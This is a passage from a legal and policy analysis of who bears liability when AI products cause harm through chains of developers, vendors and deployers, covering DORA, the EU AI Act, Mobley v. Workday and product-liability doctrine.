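DORA is stricter. It makes banks and other financial firms fully responsible for complying with the law when they buy technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit," although the parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect the vendor's other customers. A 2025 EU regulation on subcontracting extends similar rights further down the chain, so in principle a European bank can audit the developer behind its vendor. However, DORA is mainly about cyberattacks, outages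 and lost data, and an audit of those risks could easily miss a change in how readily a model reassures people instead of urging caution.

### A drugstore, a hospital and a lawyer

The FTC's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid shows that a regulator can reach a similar result without a detailed outsourcing rule. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition from outside vendors in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, accused or searched innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. One vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the system before using it or track its errors afterward.

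The FTC brought its case against Rite Aid alone, using its general power over unfair business practices. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. The order banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years and set conditions for similar systems after that. The order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025, but is still a useful guide to what the FTC considers careless. Most of the alleged failures had nothing to do with access to the vendor's algorithm. For example, Rite Aid could have counted how often its employees stopped the wrong person without that access.

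A 2024 federal regulation on "patient care decision support tools" covers only discrimination. Health providers that receive federal money must not discriminate through such tools, whoever made them. Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The hospital could be in breach if the message assistant began to reassure Spanish-speaking patients more readily than others. But the rule would not help the patient with the swollen calf if the assistant missed blood clots equally often in everyone. The duty to identify risky tools is also poorly suited to a language model, which may infer a patient's background from the wording of a message without having any field labeled "race."

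Hospitals may soon get less information from vendors, too. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health-record software have had to tell users how the predictive tools they supply were developed and tested. In December 2025, the health department proposed to remove that requirement in order to reduce the burden on software companies. Hospitals would have the same duty not to discriminate even if it were removed.

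Lawyers have the simplest rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The Supreme Court called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" in 1989. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by the cases when the court questioned them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 without needing to know why the model had invented the cases. Guidance from the American Bar Association in 2024 lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, but doesn't let lawyers leave professional judgment to the software.

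This rule works well because the responsible person can easily prevent the harm. Looking up a cited case takes a lawyer a few minutes and requires no knowledge of AI. A hospital could likewise have a nurse check every reply, but if the assistant sends 2,000 a week, that would use up much of the time it was supposed to save. For such products, a firm has to rely on testing and sampling, which will sometimes miss an error even though an outsourcing rule can make the firm pay for it.

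### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The rules so far concentrate on the firm at the end of the chain, but the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives each layer its own duties. It calls the developer the provider of a "general-purpose AI model" and the vendor the provider of an "AI system." The heaviest duties for vendors and deployers apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and emergency medical triage, and some medical devices. The hospital's message assistant would probably qualify as either a triage system or a medical device.

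A developer must give vendors documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and must keep it up to date. It must include the model's intended tasks, how it can connect to other software and what kinds of data it was trained on. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. The vendor of a high-risk system must test it, provide instructions to deployers, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The vendor also needs a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access they will provide, which should give it some leverage over a developer.

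The deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the vendor and suspend use. It must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months. In the hospital case, a nurse's concern could reach the vendor under these duties, but the vendor's report might not reach the developer in a form that helped it find the fault.

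A company can move into a heavier role by changing a product. A deployer or reseller becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name on the system;
- substantially modifies it;
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the hospital bought an ordinary office chatbot and used it to decide which patients needed urgent care, the hospital would take on the vendor's duties. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A hospital that ignored such a restriction could end up with the most duties while having the least information to meet them.

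Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider of that *model* if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Hardly any vendor's fine-tuning would come close. This spares small firms paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. A vendor that caused such a change would still have its duties as the provider of a high-risk system, but would not have to document the altered model as a developer would.

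Developers' duties under the AI Act have applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then get two more years to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. In 2026, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules. Those for listed uses such as hiring and lending moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. A developer must therefore pass information to the vendor, but the Act does not yet require the vendor or the hospital to do much with it.

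Breaches of the Act lead to fines and orders, not compensation for victims. An injured patient in Europe would sue under national law or the EU's rules on defective products, which a later section covers.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado tried a similar division of duties in its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the law to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from January 1, 2027 and drops the general duty of reasonable care. Developers must give deployers information about a tool's intended uses and limitations and tell them about material updates. Deployers must tell people when a tool helps to make an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them, and must offer an explanation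 and human review if the decision goes against them.

This law is less demanding, but the duty to announce updates directly addresses drift. An employer that learns of an update can rerun its tests that week, whereas without notice it may find out only when rejected applicants complain.

### Can a small firm audit a large developer?

Rules that hold the deployer responsible assume that it can find out what it is buying. Small banks already struggle to do this with their core providers, the companies that run their basic account and payment systems. In a request for information, the OCC (2025) asked small banks about their difficulties with these companies, including obstacles to negotiating contracts and carrying out due diligence, according to American Banker's *OCC simplifies AML rules, explores 'anticompetitive' cores*. An exit plan may not help much either. PYMNTS's *Community Banks'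 Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) cites the fees for leaving a core provider and the lack of realistic alternatives.

A small bank's position with an AI developer is likely to be similar to its position with a core provider, or worse, because it may have no contract with the developer. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that executives at small banks want regulatory standards to deal with the added risk of relying on vendors for AI. These executives have an obvious interest in moving some of the burden elsewhere. Even so, if a thousand small banks each sent questionnaires to the same developer, they would waste a lot of effort, and the developer could ignore most of them.

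Regulators could examine the developer instead. US bank regulators can already examine many companies that perform services for banks. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the regulators proposed closer oversight of core providers, which sometimes give banks little transparency. DORA goes further by letting EU authorities directly oversee technology companies they designate as critical to finance. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none whose main business is developing foundation models. The AI Act partly fills that gap by letting the Commission demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

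Direct supervision is a good answer to the problem of bargaining power, because a developer can refuse a small bank's request for test results much more easily than a regulator's. But Van Loo's account of regulators suing banks instead of the banks' contractors suggests that regulators don't always use their power over contractors. Hospitals are in a weaker position than banks, since no US health regulator has a general power to examine every company that supplies them with software.

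Shared certification is a cheaper option. The FDIC is in early talks with bank trade groups about a body that would certify technology companies after voluntary checks (Lucy, 2026, *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*). *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026) proposes such a body. It would certify the parts of a vendor review that many banks can reuse, which would save small banks from repeating the same work, and leave judgments about a particular bank to that bank. For AI, though, a certificate covers only the version of the model that was tested, so it could be out of date after the next update unless the body tested again.

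Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but also regulate its suppliers, according to what each contributed to the risk, knew about it and could have prevented. Microsoft helped fund their research, but as a large supplier it would face more regulation under the proposal, so the funding is not an obvious reason to distrust the conclusion. Reed and colleagues also doubt that regulators can manage the risks of autonomous AI by reviewing firms' conduct after the event, which makes early notice of changes more important.

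The objection about small deployers is therefore strong against requiring them to audit the developer, but much weaker against requiring them to test the product. A regulator can examine how a developer tests its updates and whether it warns customers about them, but is unlikely to know how one bank's assistant handles a message about a missing $900. The bank can find out by testing the assistant on a few hundred saved messages, without access to the model.

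## Can the software vendor be sued as the deployer's agent?

The patient with the swollen calf can sue the hospital, but a job applicant rejected by a hundred employers has little evidence against any of them and may know only that they all used the same software. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in San Francisco, is the leading American test of whether such an applicant can sue the software vendor. The court has let the case proceed on the theory that the vendor is the employers' agent, but it has not decided whether the software discriminates.

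### A hundred rejections

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its software since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts why he suspects the software. He applied for a job at Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job that allegedly matched the work he was already doing there on contract. His résumé also contained clues to his race and age, including his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college.

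Mobley's remaining claims are for disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. He has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity, but not that anyone intended it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his intentional discrimination claims in 2024 because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended the disparity, and merely knowing about it would not be enough.

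Disparate impact is therefore well suited to value drift, which a vendor may neither intend nor notice. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered two federal agencies to stop using the theory in enforcement. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on it.

### An agent but not an employment agency

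The federal laws in the case prohibit discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) explains that the complaint gave few details and never alleged whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint. Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting him, which argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of the employers.

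In July 2024, Judge Lin accepted the theory that Workday was the employers' agent but rejected the theory that it was an employment agency. An employment agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, while Workday screened people who had already applied. Mobley had found the jobs himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday only when he clicked to apply.

The agent theory succeeded because all three federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent." Judge Lin followed appeals courts in other parts of the country that had treated an outside firm as an employer's agent if the employer delegated one of its traditional functions to the firm. Deciding whom to reject and whom to interview is such a function, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of it to Workday's tools. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading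 résumés in an office. Since the agent is Workday itself, she did not have to decide whether a program can be an employee or commit a tort.

An employer's lack of control tends to protect it under respondeat superior, but in *Mobley* it counted in favor of allowing a suit against the vendor. An earlier appeals decision had protected supervisors from personal liability, partly because an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will soon stop it. Judge Lin reasoned that Workday's customers did not appear to have such tight control over Workday or its tools.

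She also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers that it does so. The lawyer agreed that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Without agent liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable. This is a good argument for treating the vendor as an agent, but it doesn't quite fit the claims that survived, since an employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing about it. For those claims, the better argument is practical. One vendor can correct a tool that thousands of employers use, and one lawsuit can reveal a pattern that no single rejection would.

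The ruling has limited authority because it comes from one trial judge, who was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Workday's broadest argument was that the statutes never make an agent separately liable. Judge Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and that it was wrong anyway, but another court could accept it.

### The vendor's AI and the employer's criteria

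Most software vendors are not agents under this ruling. Judge Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider whose service delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Workday was different because its tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, instead of mechanically applying rules the employer had set.

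She used the same distinction in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), which let older applicants join Mobley's age claim. The group includes people whom Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" but did not recommend, if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. It excludes anyone the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen.

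The distinction is easy to apply to a birth-date filter but much harder to apply to a tool that learns from the employer. Mobley alleges that one Workday product can detect that an employer disfavors certain candidates and then recommend fewer of them. Workday says this product only connects employers to other companies' AI, but it offered no evidence of that at the hearing. If the allegation is right, the software decided to act on a preference that came from the employer. Judge Lin deferred the question of how far employers' preferences explain any disparity.

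Language models would blur the distinction further. Suppose an employer tells a screening assistant to prefer "adaptable" candidates, and after an update the assistant starts treating long careers at one company as a sign of inflexibility. Older applicants' scores fall, although the employer's criterion has not changed. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, the lower scores seem attributable to the vendor's AI, because the model determines what counts as "adaptable." No court has ruled on such a case, and the vendor would argue that the employer chose the word.

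The product can also change when the vendor buys another company. Workday bought HiredScore in 2024, and the court has treated HiredScore's features as part of the same platform, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026). Strydom, who advises employers in New Zealand, concludes that they should record which features they turned on, which criteria they set and why.

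### From one applicant to 15,000

The May 2025 order preliminarily certified a collective action, which people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and did not get a recommendation from its AI. The standard for preliminary certification is low, and certification mainly lets the court notify people who may want to join.

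Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone. Judge Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

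The age claim could still fail for a reason unrelated to AI. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On June 22, 2026, she also allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the act could not protect people outside California applying for jobs elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she disagreed because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. At this stage, a vendor's location can therefore allow applicants around the country, and even abroad, to bring claims under one state's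 law.

Workday also argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Judge Lin rejected this too, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a California Supreme Court case about a company that medically screened job applicants for employers. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities the act regulates. This matters when an applicant cannot tell which employer did what. In 2024, Judge Lin had dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday aided and abetted discrimination, because he had not named an employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew of it. He does not have to do either to hold Workday directly liable.

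California has since written much of this into regulations. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 1, 2025, define an agent as someone who performs a function traditionally exercised by an employer, such as screening applicants, including through an automated decision system. The rules treat that agent as an employer. Ordinary spreadsheet software generally doesn't count as an automated decision system. Covered employers must also keep data from these systems for four years. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether anyone tested the system for bias, how recently, and what they did about the results. The date of the last test matters most when the vendor has updated the model since then.

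### Who has the evidence?

Proving that a screening tool disadvantages older applicants requires comparing its scores with the applicants' ages. Workday hosts both the scores and the applications, but under its contracts the data belongs to the employers. In May 2025, Judge Lin thought that Workday could probably access the data it needed to notify applicants, because the contracts allow access under a court order. A year later, the applicants asked for their own access to the data and lost.

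On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, since it had no right to obtain the data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some of the other companies the applicants had subpoenaed were telling the applicants to ask Workday. Judge Lin sent back the question of whether Workday nonetheless *possessed* the data on its servers. In July, according to Strydom, the court found that it did not, because the data sits in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from opening freely. The applicants can still seek the data from employers, but possibly only one company at a time.

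The same division makes drift hard to detect before anyone sues. Suppose an update leaves younger applicants with a 40 percent chance of a "good" or "strong" rating but lowers older applicants' chance to 34 percent. An employer with 100 applicants in each group would expect older applicants to get about six fewer of these ratings. That is weak evidence, because a fair tool would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about two times in five. If 100 such employers combined their results, chance could not plausibly explain the same six-point gap. But each employer sees only its own applicants, and the vendor, which has all the scores, may not be free to examine them.

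Applicants' privacy is one good reason to deny a vendor access to its customers' files, but the firms could still agree to combine anonymous totals. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate for access to their own scoring data and to the results of any bias tests.

Judge Beeler also let Workday keep its own bias tests secret. She held that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the tests were meant to inform legal advice, not for business use. Workday has told the public that it tests its products rigorously, but she held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. This could discourage the most useful kind of testing, because a vendor that wants its results to stay privileged has a reason to keep them with its lawyers rather than share them with the engineers who could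 correct a drifting model.

### The fight over group treatment

On September 14, 2026, the applicants asked Judge Lin to certify the case as a class action. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. The applicants, citing a Workday witness, say more than 356 million applications went through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

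Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that two different companies had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It also argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

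If the features really work differently for each customer, a single verdict about all of them would make little sense. Workday also says that the applicants' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is a serious gap in the applicants' case, but it results partly from the rulings on data, so it is weak evidence that the tools are fair.

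Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This makes it harder to blame the AI for any particular rejection. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections will report rejections either way, so only a comparison of rejection rates would show whether the AI made a difference.

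Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins them, applicants could still sue individually, but few could afford the statistical work for a claim over one lost job.

### What the theory leaves out

Suing the vendor as an agent does not release the employer from liability. The court's 2024 order quotes the Supreme Court's 1978 statement that an employer cannot "avoid his responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programs" to others. Mobley chose to sue only Workday, but an employer that turned on a biased feature could also be liable for the same rejection. Its contract with the vendor may determine which of them finally pays.

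The theory also depends on the wording of the statute. Anti-discrimination laws impose duties on employers, and the words "any agent" extend those duties to a vendor that would otherwise owe none. Medical negligence law has no equivalent phrase. The patient with the swollen calf could sue the message assistant's vendor for its own carelessness, but calling it the hospital's agent would not make it liable without fault.

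The theory also does not clearly reach the developer of a foundation model. Workday's case involves a vendor and its customers, and no separate developer is a defendant. If a vendor built a screening tool on another company's model, the employer would have delegated its screening to the vendor, not the developer. The developer would argue that it is like the maker of a spreadsheet program.

An applicant could answer that the model, unlike a spreadsheet, evaluates the résumé and produces the score. Agency law also recognizes subagents, whom an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. But a subagent has to agree to act for the principal, and a developer that sells general access to a model usually hasn't agreed to that. A developer that sold its own hiring tool directly to employers would be in Workday's position, but one that supplies only the model would more likely be liable, if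 at all, for the model itself.

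## When does the model's developer answer directly?

The developer of a foundation model can be liable to a patient it has never dealt with, either because it was careless or because its model was a defective product. American law has let people sue manufacturers they never dealt with since *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). The owner of a Buick was hurt when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. New York's highest court held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the fault.

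Buick was like the vendor in the hospital's chain. Judge Benjamin Cardozo left open whether the car's owner could have sued the wheel's maker, who was more like the developer. Courts later allowed such suits when the part itself was faulty, but it is hard to decide what makes an AI model faulty.

### Negligence and the general-purpose model

Learned Hand's formula can make negligence easier to show against a developer than against a hospital, because one update reaches many hospitals. Suppose that testing an update on medical messages would cost the developer $200,000 and would lower the chance of a $2 million injury by a tenth of a percentage point at each of 500 hospitals. The tests would reduce the expected loss by $2,000 per hospital, or $1 million in all. That is more than they cost, so skipping them is negligent under the formula. The developer would reply that medicine is one of thousands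 of uses and that it can't run a special test for each.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence suits foundation models best, though most scholars of AI liability have wanted to replace it with something stricter. A foundation model can work as a chatbot, a tool or an agent in almost any field, and negligence covers almost any conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. Product liability covers only products that somebody has sold or distributed. If a thief steals a badly guarded model, or a model attacks an outsider during testing, there has been no sale, but the developer may still have been careless.

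A negligence rule also allows for benefits that the developer isn't paid for. Suppose that a model's answers to medical questions prevent $10 million of harm a year and cause $2 million, while the developer earns $1 million from them. Under strict liability, the developer would pay out more than it earned and might block medical questions, even though the public is better off with the answers. Under negligence, it could let the model keep answering them as long as it took reasonable care.

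Critics object that nobody can trace an error through the inner workings of a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts judge human carelessness without understanding the brain. A jury would look at how the developer tested the model and why the developer released it. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update contains this kind of evidence, because the company released the update despite its expert testers' doubts. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, point out that the companies that warn most honestly about their models create the most evidence against themselves. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious drawback of any liability rule, because it discourages developers from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that AI also needs regulation that applies before harm occurs.

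Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. The patient must show that proper testing would have prevented the injury, but the tests might have missed the problem. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil considers this a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a judge or jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This reasoning fits a missed emergency after an untested update well.

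Negligence law gives much less protection against lost money or distress. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. To fill this gap, Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Even this duty probably would not help the bank customer whose theft report the assistant dismissed, because the assistant was mistaken, not fraudulent.

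Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises a more basic doubt about whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. As with nondelegable duties, the patient would bear the whole loss if every firm had been careful. Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for a narrow class of egregious malfunctions, but thinks changing the rules of evidence would achieve most of the same benefit.

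### When the behavior is evidence of fault

Developers hold most of the evidence of how they tested their models, and the outside experts who could explain it to a jury may not want to, because many used to work for developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. A victim who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury, which could infer carelessness from the behavior alone. The developer could still argue that it had been careful, and in a stronger version of the doctrine, it would have to prove this.

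The proposal extends an old rule. In 1863, an English court heard the case of a passerby hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window. The court let a jury infer that someone in the warehouse had been careless, since barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone is. Many American states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions when it acts in a way that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. Under the second, it malfunctions when it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or third parties. The hospital's assistant would not meet the first definition, because a nurse who told the patient to rest would have made a mistake, not committed a crime. It might well meet the second, since people would expect a tool that sorts surgical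 patients' messages to pass one about a swollen calf to a nurse.

In a chain of vendors, however, the reply suggests that somebody was careless but doesn't show who. The Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court required all of them to explain what they had done. A court could treat the developer, vendor and hospital the same way, which would give each a reason to produce its records. But this would extend *Ybarra* considerably, because the staff in that case were all looking after one unconscious patient, and a developer may not know that the hospital exists.

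### Three kinds of defect

Product liability is concerned less with how carefully a company behaved than with what it sold. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of the subject describes three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defect:** the product departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was.
- **Design defect:** a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
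- **Warning defect:** reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

Only liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. The other two tests are close to negligence.

A manufacturing defect usually means one bad item, such as a cracked bottle, whereas every customer of a hosted model gets the same version. Herbosch would still treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. A victim could also argue that a model has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the developer's published description of its intended behavior. That argument would fit cases of value drift, but it would penalize developers that publish detailed descriptions.

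Design defects raise a different difficulty because, as Ramakrishnan points out, training finds a model's weights by trial and error, so nobody designs them in the usual sense. If the complaint is that the developer tested too little, telling a jury to look for a better design may only confuse it. This objection is weaker when the harm comes from an update, because the previous version is an alternative design known to work. OpenAI restored GPT-4o's earlier version in about a day. In California, once a victim shows that a design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer might show that its new version is better overall, but it would still have to explain why hospitals couldn't keep the old one.

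### Is a model a product?

American courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California allowed product liability claims over some features of social media platforms. The same year, a California state judge held that such platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them continue.

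The first major ruling on a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

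The distinction between an app and its ideas matters for a tool that gives advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because the information in a book is not a product, but it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. The patient should therefore argue that the message assistant failed at its job of passing an urgent message to a nurse, not simply that it gave bad medical advice.

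Product liability can reach every seller in a chain, so the patient could sue the vendor even if the fault was in the developer's model. The hospital is less exposed to such a claim, because American courts usually treat hospitals as providing a service rather than selling the products they use.

### Is a drifting model a sound part?

A developer that supplies only the model has a further defense. Under the component-parts rule, the maker of a component is liable only if the component itself is defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in integrating it into a finished product and the integration made that product defective. Otherwise, the company that built the finished product is responsible for it.

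The rule protected DuPont in litigation over jaw implants. A company called Vitek made the implants with Teflon bought from DuPont. The implants broke down in patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. In 1996, a federal appeals court rejected the claims because Teflon was safe for many uses and DuPont had not helped to design the implants. If suppliers were liable in such cases, they would need experts on every product their customers might make.

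A developer could say the same about a general-purpose model. The update may have made the model slightly more reassuring, which does no harm in most products and improves some. The vendor chose to use the model for medical messages and wrote the instructions. This defense would be strong if the assistant had always been too reassuring.

Drift weakens it because the model changed after the vendor had built a product on it. A closer comparison is a steelmaker that changes its alloy but keeps the grade name. The new alloy might be fine for fences, but a bridge builder who had tested the old one would reasonably call the new steel unsound. Likewise, a vendor can't safely design a product around a model that may change without notice.

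The patient's best product claim against the developer is therefore often failure to warn. Under the 1998 restatement, a seller may have to warn customers after a sale if it should know of a substantial risk and can identify the people who need the warning. A developer can easily identify the companies that use its API because it has a list of them. If it announces an update, explains how the model's behavior has changed and keeps the old version available for a while, a vendor that ignores the notice is much more to blame. If the vendor had asked for a specific version and received a different one, the developer would have little excuse.

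The rule also protects a developer less if the developer helps build the finished product. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, based on allegations that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. A developer that works with a vendor to tune a model for hospitals could face the same claim. Merely hosting the model is probably not enough to support such a claim.

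### The EU's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and counts AI developers as manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, although an update that substantially changes a product's risks may make it count as a new product. The revised directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

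A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Its control covers updates it supplies and updates from other firms that it authorizes or consents to. A vendor that lets its product switch to each new version of the developer's model would probably be responsible for those updates as well as its own.

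The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, and the victim can collect the full amount from either. The component maker avoids liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the finished product's design or to instructions from that product's maker. This defense resembles the American component-parts rule, except that the component maker, here the model's developer, bears the burden of proof.

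A victim who presents a plausible claim can also ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the defendant does not comply or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

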